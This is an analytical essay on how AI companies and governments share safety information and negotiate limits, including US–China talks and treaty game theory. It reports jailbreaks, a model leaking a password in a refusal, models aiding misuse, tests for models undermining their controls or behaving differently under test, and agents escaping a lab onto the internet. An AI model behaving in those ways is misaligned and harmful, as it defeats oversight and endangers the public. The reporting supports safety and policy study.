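Rival companies have found several things they can share without giving much away. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to tell one another about three kinds of problem, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as flaws in models, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping people make biological weapons.

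By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used what they shared to develop tests for questions in biology and computer security that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Jailbreaks are about the easiest safety knowledge to share, because a company that warns its competitors about one helps protect the public from criminals they all want to stop and reveals very little about how it built its own model.

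All six members are American, so this cooperation doesn't directly improve the safety of Chinese models. The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside the group, beginning with other developers of the most advanced AI. But American companies also have reasons to cooperate against Chinese ones. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* describes their concern about distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Warnings about such copying protect the companies' lead, whether or not they also improve safety.

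In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, after each company had relaxed some of the safeguards around its models. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than two of OpenAI's models at resisting jailbreaks. In one test, Claude identified a user's attempt to trick it into revealing a password, but included the password in its refusal. Claude also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether models make things up. OpenAI's models refused less often but made things up more often.

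Anthropic's tests also found problems. Three of OpenAI's four models were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

The exercise gave each company tests it had not thought of and an outside critic with no reason to be lenient. It was carefully limited. OpenAI tested Claude through the public interface customers use, so it learned nothing about Claude's weights or training. OpenAI warned that the tests did not support sweeping comparisons, because each company knew its own models better. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, and by the time OpenAI published its results in August, it had already launched a newer model, GPT-5.

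Researchers from competing companies can also publish basic science together. In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety group. The paper gives a mathematical account of why some of a model's habits become more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, will favour habits that help in every task, such as seeking reward.

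A developer could use this account to find out which part of its training was making a model deceptive. The developer could presumably also use it to encourage whatever habits it liked, so the work may advance capabilities as a side effect. The companies' researchers were willing to publish it anyway, though only the Apollo staff put their names to the broader claims about how such research would reduce AI risks.

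### Outside assessors and their right to publish

A company can also let an independent group examine its secrets and publish the findings. Rivals and the public then find out whether the safeguards work without seeing everything the group saw. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions.

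OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes and for how long the assessors must wait before publishing. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The assignments are narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits it was working under.

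That right soon proved useful. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called it much more restrictive than he had promised.

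Some redaction is reasonable, since a report that explained exactly how to defeat a company's safeguards would help criminals. But the details a company wants to remove may be the ones another company needs. A rival that reads "the monitoring system missed some attacks" learns that it should worry about its own system, but not how to repair it.

### Who may talk to whom

Competition law limits what companies may say to each other. Competitors can probably discuss the flaws they have found legally, but if they agree to delay their next models, they are restricting supply, and a regulator could treat them as a cartel. Lawyers for the Frontier Model Forum's members helped define the scope of its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and the Forum says that its system complies with the law. It still asks for clearer legal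 protections to encourage companies to share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Companies may therefore find it easiest to exchange warnings about outsiders and hardest to agree on the restraint that is most needed in a race.

The public can't easily tell how well the system works. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, notes that the full agreement is secret, so outsiders don't know how the Forum enforces it, if at all. The comment also gives a good reason for privacy, which is that a company's lawyers and press officers might approve sending another laboratory worrying research that they would never let the public see.

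Employees who misjudge these limits, or whose employers think they have, can lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three disputed this account and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

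The public evidence doesn't show who was right. A company needs to control its secrets, and a leak can do harm even if the employee meant well. But sharing between companies depends on staff who know what is worth sharing, and they will probably say less than the rules allow if they are unsure what the rules are. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged their colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

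### When a defence is also a weapon

Sharing is hardest in computer security, because defenders need to know where a flaw is to repair it, and anyone with the same knowledge can try to exploit it first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others had a similar tool.

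The restriction delayed general access only until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This delay may be the best anyone can do with such knowledge. However, it favours whoever the company admits to the programme, and a rival government outside it might reasonably worry more about American hackers than about its own unrepaired software.

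By issuing the warning, Anthropic also told competitors that it had built a model that could find the flaws. Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme, begun in February, to give security experts special access. Public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement caused the expansion or changed OpenAI's plans for new models.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), the economist Haotian Ding models a laboratory deciding whether to publish proof of a danger. A public warning helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, so the rival may hurry to catch up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they publish less often. In one numerical example, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up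 after 61% of warnings. The warnings still reduce the chance of an accident, but only by 0.024 percentage points.

Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings can backfire. With a larger reward in the same example, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others publish. But the rival then speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody had warned. This can't happen in the model when a laboratory's only motive is to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, because such a laboratory stays silent unless it expects the warning to do more good than harm.

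A private channel to defenders works much better in this example, provided the rival can't see it. Advanced laboratories can then send some of their warnings privately. If the rival often sped up after public warnings, they would send them all privately, and a public warning would no longer indicate that anyone was ahead. The rival therefore speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. More laboratories of both kinds report what they find, and accidents fall by more than six times as much.

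The Frontier Model Forum isn't fully suited to confidential warnings about dangerous new capabilities, because its members are the competitors a laboratory would want to hide its progress from. A report to the Forum might reach the people who could defend against the capability, but it would also reach five rivals. A laboratory that wanted to warn defenders without starting a race would do better to tell a government agency or the makers of the vulnerable software, if it trusted them to keep quiet.

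## Why a shared danger does not by itself produce an agreement

A company can warn its rivals about a danger without anyone's permission. An agreement to limit AI is harder, because rivals have to accept the same terms, keep to them for years and believe the others are doing the same. Scholars of international relations have long studied why governments fail to cooperate even when they want the same thing. Three of their explanations apply to AI, and would still apply if every government fully understood the danger.

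### Choosing between agreements

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied disputes over international communications, including radio frequencies. He argued that governments could often see several agreements that would leave everyone better off, and were fighting over which one to adopt. Many scholars at the time thought the main difficulty was reaching any such agreement.

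Suppose the United States and China both want to limit the chips that each uses to develop AI. One treaty would freeze both countries' stocks at their present size, which would preserve the American lead. Another would set the same limit for both. With invented values, the choice might look like this:

| Outcome | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present size | 7 | 4 |
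| Equal limits | 5 | 6 |
| No treaty | 3 | 3 |

Each country prefers either treaty to none, but they disagree about which treaty is better. New evidence that AI is dangerous would not resolve that disagreement. If both governments decided that having no treaty was worth only 1, they would be more eager to sign something, but the United States would still want the freeze and China would still want equal limits.

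Krasner thought power usually decides such disputes. A strong state can choose who takes part, act first so that others must adapt, or change what others stand to gain. The United States could write AI standards with its allies and leave China to accept or reject them. It could also offer China better chips in return for accepting the freeze. China could threaten to cut off the rare earths that chipmakers need.

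Weaker states did better in Krasner's cases when they could disrupt an activity for everyone. The United States photographed other countries from space whether or not they agreed, because those countries could not stop it. But countries without a radio frequency could jam other countries' signals, so even strong states needed their consent. AI is probably more like radio. If a badly controlled system anywhere could cause a disaster everywhere, even a country far behind in AI has something to bargain with.

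### Holding out for better terms

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) starts from the familiar argument that a long future together helps governments cooperate, because a government that cheats stands to lose many years of benefits. Fearon pointed out that a long future also makes it more worthwhile to hold out for better terms, because the government that gets them will enjoy them for longer.

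Suppose a treaty on AI chips will matter for T more years, until new technology makes it obsolete, and is worth $30 billion a year to the side whose terms prevail and $20 billion a year to the other. A government can give in now and collect $20 billion a year, or it can hold out for a year, losing $20 billion, in the hope that its rival gives in first. If the rival does so with probability q, the government can expect an extra $10 billion × q in each of the remaining T − 1 years. Holding out therefore pays when q is greater than 2/(T − 1).

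If the treaty will matter for only three years, holding out is never worthwhile. If it will matter for five, holding out is worthwhile when the rival is more than 50% likely to give in, and if it will matter for 21, a chance of just over 10% is enough. Both governments could easily think their chances are that good, and they would then go without a treaty they both want.

A shared danger makes delay more harmful. Suppose each year without a treaty carries a 5% chance of a disaster that wipes out all the later benefits. For the 21-year treaty, the chance of success needed to justify holding out then rises from 10% to about 21%. The danger therefore discourages holding out, but it doesn't end the standoff. It also gives a new advantage to whichever government seems less afraid, because its rival will expect it to hold out for longer. A government that is privately alarmed about AI therefore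 has a reason to sound relaxed in public.

AI makes this problem unusually bad because an agreement on who may build superintelligence could settle the balance of power permanently, which would give governments good reason to fight over the terms for years. They would find it easier to agree on a six-month pause, since slightly worse terms would do them little harm in that time. But a short agreement is easier to break, because a government that cheats has less cooperation to lose. Governments would also have to argue over the terms again at each renewal.

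Fearon's argument also implies that governments have little reason to bargain hard over promises they don't expect anyone to enforce. Rivals may therefore agree quickly about AI because they share a serious interest in the subject, or because the agreement requires very little of them.

### When a rival gains more

A government may also reject an agreement that would benefit it because its rival would gain more. Joseph Grieco called this the problem of relative gains in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that a government values an agreement at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it cares about the difference.

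For example, suppose the United States and China are considering pooling their methods for testing AI models. The United States would gain 4, and China, which has more to learn, would gain 7. If k is 0.5, the pool is worth 2.5 to the United States and it should join. If k is 2, the pool is worth −2 and it should refuse. It would refuse even if it were certain that China would never cheat, so better inspections would not help. Grieco expected k to be higher when the partner is an old adversary and when the gains could later be turned into military power, both of which are true of the United States and China.

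Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the argument is strong only when two states care about nobody but each other. If Europe is added to the example but stays out of the pool and gains nothing, the average gain of America's two rivals is 3.5, less than America's own 4. If American officials care equally about both rivals, the pool improves America's position, however high k is. A state that refuses every unequal deal also risks its rivals making deals with each other.

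Snidal's reply works well for trade, where dozens of countries matter, but less well for the most advanced AI, because so much of it comes from two countries. If American officials gave China's gain nine times as much weight as Europe's, they would refuse to join the pool once k passed about 1.7. With China as the only rival, the limit would be about 1.3, so adding Europe makes little difference.

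In Robert Powell's model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care only about how well they do themselves. They still worry about a rival's larger gain because the rival might use it to attack them. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, even a small gap could later lead to defeat, and cooperation breaks down. If war would be ruinous for everyone, a state can let its rival gain more.

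This account is the most useful of the three for AI because it shows that the disagreement depends on whether nuclear weapons continue to make war between the United States and China extremely costly. If they do, an unequal agreement on AI is tolerable. But if AI could enable a strike that disables the other side's nuclear forces, even a modest gap could be fatal. Fearon's doubts about such a strike are therefore also a reason to be hopeful about agreements. However, an official who wrongly believes that AI will make a disarming strike possible will still refuse an unequal agreement.

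Powell's argument also suggests that the obstacle depends on what the agreement covers. A telephone line for reporting accidents gives neither country much military power, but advanced chips might give a great deal.

### Checking that rivals comply

Even governments that accept the same terms need a way to check that the other side is keeping to them. How reliable the checks must be depends on the game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side got 0.70 from mutual restraint, 0.90 from racing alone and 0.56 if both raced. If catching a cheat sets off an ordinary race, cheating is the better choice unless inspectors have at least a 59% chance of catching it. In the trust dilemma neither side wanted to cheat, so inspectors would only have to reassure each side about the other. Both cases assume that inspectors catch cheating in time, so inspections every six months would be little use if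 a company could build a decisive lead in three months.

Nuclear treaties were easier to verify because inspectors could count large objects. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors checked what came out of the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk. This let them learn whether the factory was still making banned missiles without seeing everything inside it. Inspectors could not monitor an AI model this way, because it can leave a data centre over a cable or do all its work inside.

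Many proposals for AI therefore count computing power instead. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law later that year. The idea was that more computing power generally produces a more capable model, and that huge data centres are hard to hide.

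Anthropic has since weakened the case for that number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, yet a treaty banning larger training runs would have allowed them all. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress, and that outsiders usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

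A limit of this kind also becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year (an invented figure), after two years a developer could use 10^26 operations to build a model that would have needed 16 times as many when the treaty began. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but each time they would have to renegotiate it and guess how much their rivals' secret algorithms had improved.

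Counting chips is still worthwhile. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments as well as for training the final model. A country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and fewer agents, even if no single training run breaks a limit. But the count shows how much work a country could do, and is a weak guide to how capable its best model is.

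Inspectors could learn more from records of what the chips did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would check the developer's account of the training run against these snapshots. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret data centre. This might show whether a developer had trained a model in a forbidden way, however little compute the training used, but somebody would have to build the system and persuade both countries to install it.

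Inspectors would have to test AI models, including unreleased ones, to find out how capable they are. As Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), arms inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see enough to help their own government attack it. If they see less, they can't detect cheating. Many arms agreements fail because no level of inspection is both thorough enough and safe enough.

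This worry is realistic. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who thinks the United States should keep talking to China about AI safety partly to learn what China is doing. Without talks, Chu warned, Americans would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would confirm the fears of any Chinese official who suspected that safety talks were a form of spying.

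### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments' record since 2024 is a rough test of these theories. If Powell is right, the governments should find it easiest to agree on warnings about accidents and hardest on anything that could give one of them a military advantage.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and they issued no joint statement. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either country, since neither had announced a plan to let AI launch its nuclear weapons, and it included no way to verify compliance. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) says the recent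 history of such engagement has "yielded little other than frustration".

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI. Both countries had become more worried after Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April how well AI could hack. But by July, Chow reported, the governments had announced few details. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, described extensive overlapping interests and noted that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. It blamed the lack of progress on Americans who saw AI as a zero-sum contest, and on their restrictions on investment, chips and cloud computing.

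By the time Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit in September 2026, both the United States and China had seen AI systems act outside the limits of their tests. The German Marshall Fund lists OpenAI's agents, Google's Gemini and China's Kimi K3 among them. Officials had already held a first discussion of AI during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing AI and trade together lets negotiators exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a quarrel over tariffs could then stop the talks about safety.

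Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese called it AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", which was Trump's term. The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it suggests that the two governments may well describe their obligations differently too.

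Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Both leaders thus acknowledged a common danger, but neither accepted a limit on his own country's AI.

Before the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he did not propose that either country slow down. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who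 would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

The leaders met on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither account includes rules for the incident channel or a limit on developing AI.

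Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers all major military operations. But the governments have not defined a "major" operation or said how much a person must do to be involved. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice might count as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

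### What they still dispute

Disputes over technology continued throughout these meetings. The table compares the two governments' positions. The positions on serious incidents come from Bessent's speech, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, and from China's September announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The others come from AsiaOne, Xinhua, People's Daily and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

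| Subject | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Each side should alert the other directly | Each side should communicate about incidents |
| Military use | Humans must take part in major operations | AI must stay under human control (no mention of the military) |
| Chips | China may not buy the best ones or rent them abroad | Restrictions hurt businesses in both countries and hold back China's development |
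| Copying of models | China makes "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American models' abilities | The United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry" |

Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American companies needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using.

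The record fits Powell's argument fairly well. The governments agreed to warn each other about accidents but made no progress on chips or copying, where one side's gain could become military power. A simpler explanation is that they agreed to whatever required them to give up the least. The understanding on military AI fits this explanation better. It concerns power as directly as anything in the table, and if the leaders did accept it, they could do so because it left each of them free to decide what it meant.

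Krasner's argument helps explain China's reaction to Amodei's September essay, in which he called for both a slowdown coordinated with China and continued chip restrictions on China. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". An American might think a slowdown that preserves America's lead benefits everyone, but to China it looks like the freeze in Krasner's example, a treaty that suits the other side.

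Neither government seems to be in a hurry to settle on terms, which may be partly because each expects better terms later. Bessent believes that China is probably "many years behind" in making chips, so he can expect America's position to improve with time. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A Chinese official could conclude from those scores that waiting will help China. If both sides are optimistic, both will hold out, as in Fearon's model. So far, though, the two countries have not publicly discussed a treaty to limit AI, so they have had few terms to hold out for.

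Some experts think the countries should start with modest talks. At an October event, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that they begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including ones already in the news. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He thought experts could discuss technical problems, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, without either country accepting limits. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong model for now, because the countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He preferred working on standards and guidelines.

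Their advice suits the obstacles because talks about testing don't require anyone to settle the dispute over chips, and a government can stop sharing whenever it feels exposed. But if governments exchange only what is already public, as in Chan's approach, they learn very little.

The incident channel has a similar weakness. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escape and begin attacking computers abroad. An early warning would help Americans stop them, which is in both countries' interest. But the United States would also learn what the agents can do and perhaps how to disable them, and the warning might give American officials a reason to demand tighter restrictions on the company. China would therefore be tempted not to report the attack until it became public. The United States would face the same temptation if the agents were American. The channel will be most valuable if governments decide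 in advance which incidents they must report and promise not to punish each other for reporting them. They could discuss this when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have sought an agreement that includes more countries and the companies themselves. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing of their models "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

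The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. It could still be useful, because two of its signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, build some of the world's most capable models. But both still compete with companies that promised nothing, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a signatory skip a test that would slow it down. Both were also arranging to admit outside assessors that autumn, so the Call may not have changed their behavior much.

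Three weeks later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. So far nobody has joined it. Burnham wants to pursue it in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

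That is both its main advantage over the Paris Call and its main difficulty. The Paris signatories could go ahead without Washington and Beijing, but the G20 normally adopts its declarations by consensus, so either government could block any wording it disliked. Burnham's list includes no limit on how capable AI may become and no penalty for breaking the rules. The two governments might accept human oversight as a principle, since both already endorse some version of it. Independent checks would be much harder for them to accept, because they would have to let inspectors in.

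## Which interventions fit which kind of problem

A government might refuse to let inspectors into its data centres because it doubts that AI is dangerous, because it believes in the danger but expects its rival to cheat, or because it expects to win. Better evidence of the danger helps only in the first case. A government that expects cheating needs a way to check on its rival, and one that expects to win needs a better offer or a reason to fear the race.

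*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressures to race into impatience for the reward, harm to other people, and the contest between developers. A fine for accidents would address the harm to others but leave the contest unchanged.

### When people doubt the danger or can't afford to prevent it

A public demonstration lets people see a danger they would otherwise have to take on trust. The attack on Hugging Face was an accidental demonstration, but it came late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, recounts that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were active on the internet by June. OpenAI disclosed little until the end of July. A rule requiring companies to report such escapes promptly would have given governments about two more months to respond.

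In a RAND model, the decision to speed up depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. According to the summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. A demonstration of what AI can do may encourage restraint if it makes people fear the technology more than they want it. But a general who watches AI agents shut down a power grid may want the technology more, as a weapon.

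*Strategic Preemption* predicts that disasters short of extinction will not stop a race, because the winner would still take everything. It argues that RAND's result applies before a race begins, whereas the players it models are already racing and assume the other side will continue. If so, demonstrations are most useful early. The events of 2026 fit either account, since several executives called for restraint but wanted their rivals to slow down too.

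Demonstrations also do little to address the concerns of people who worry about something else. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) had seen that summer's warnings but remained more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another. More evidence of escaping agents would not address that fear.

Scientific assessments suit governments that agree a danger exists but disagree about its size. Experts from many countries review the evidence together, so no government has to rely on a rival's scientists. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, works roughly this way. An assessment can narrow the disagreement about how likely a disaster is, but it can't settle how much a government should mind losing to a rival. If the dispute is about which country leads in AI, officials will fight over the assessment's wording.

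Cheaper safety methods help developers that accept the danger but find precautions too expensive. A developer that cares mostly about winning may use the savings to speed up development. An incident-reporting channel costs even less, and fails mainly when a government expects its rival to exploit what it reports.

Governments can make some preparations without an agreement with a rival. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American authorities could cut off the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. They found that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and legally. A shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials could identify. If the companies refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. They might also fail to find the right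 data centre, or it might have its own generators. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

A faster shutdown procedure would reduce the risk from an escaped system, but it would also give whoever controlled the procedure power over every AI company. A president could threaten to shut down a company that had refused an order. Requiring a judge to approve each shutdown within hours would guard against this, but would make shutdowns somewhat slower.

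### When each side would hold back if the other did

When two sides mistrust each other, they need restraints that they begin together and can check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until they can continue without risking catastrophe. People could keep using today's safe systems. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

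Countries might build some of the checks into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two promises such chips could support. A state could guarantee that its AI work would not significantly change the balance of power. Or it could guarantee only that its AI would not threaten other countries' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The narrower promise is easier to accept because it lets the leading state keep getting richer. It also addresses what Powell thought states fear most about a rival's larger gain, which is that the rival will use it to attack them.

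*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests using objective tests to check compliance without revealing how a system works. This would reduce the fear of spying that has defeated many arms agreements, though someone would still have to make sure the developer had submitted its best system for testing.

A rival that wants to win may sign the agreement and cheat. Negotiators who are unsure whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma should therefore design inspections for the prisoner's dilemma, which needs stricter ones. *Strategic Preemption* adds that verification can slow a race during development but becomes unstable at the "breakout" stage, when one side is close enough to make a final push to win. At that stage, inspectors might alert each government that the other is about to win.

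### Sharing what the winner gains

If rivals are fighting over the rewards of AI, they can agree in advance to share them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. A leading country could supply others with chips, let them use its models, or pay them part of the money it earned.

Money, model access and chips differ in how much power they transfer. Money makes losing the race more comfortable, but a country that fears for its independence will want something it can defend itself with. Access to a model provides some protection until the owner cuts it off. Chips provide more, but the country could also use them to build a competing system, and another competitor usually makes a race more dangerous.

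A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The model's formulas imply that the choice of recipient matters a great deal.

If two teams know nothing about their capabilities, with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% without an agreement to share the prize. If both agree that a safe winner will give the loser a third of the prize, winning is worth 2/3 and losing 1/3. Losing is then half as good as winning, as it would be at an enmity of 0.5, so both teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

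Giving that third to charity instead would not reduce the risk of disaster. Winning would be worth 2/3 and losing would still be worth 0, so what each team stands to gain from winning and lose from a disaster would shrink in the same proportion. At an enmity of 0.6, giving a fifth to charity makes winning worth 0.8 while losing is still worth 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 17% to zero. Gifts to outsiders can therefore make the race safer when rivals are less hostile, but bitter rivals have to share the prize with each other.

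These results assume that the teams keep their promises and want something they can divide. A company gives up little when it promises to share distant profits, so its owners may try to escape the promise once the profits arrive. Such a promise is also the wrong remedy for a founder who wants to control the technology more than to get rich.

*Strategic Preemption* requires a larger transfer, an equal split, to remove the incentive to rush. In that model a player can't make a disaster less likely by waiting, so sharing alone has to remove the incentive. The paper also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the loss that each player would suffer. The loss from a disaster would then no longer fall equally on both players, so it would no longer cancel out of their decisions.

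Liability can't compensate anyone after human extinction. The paper argues that it could still help prevent extinction, because smaller disasters would come from the same failures as larger ones, and a developer afraid of paying for the smaller ones would help prevent both. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so it would have little extra reason to fear a bill ten times that size. Liability also needs a court that can enforce it, so it suits companies in one country better than rival governments.

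### Joint ownership on the Intelsat model

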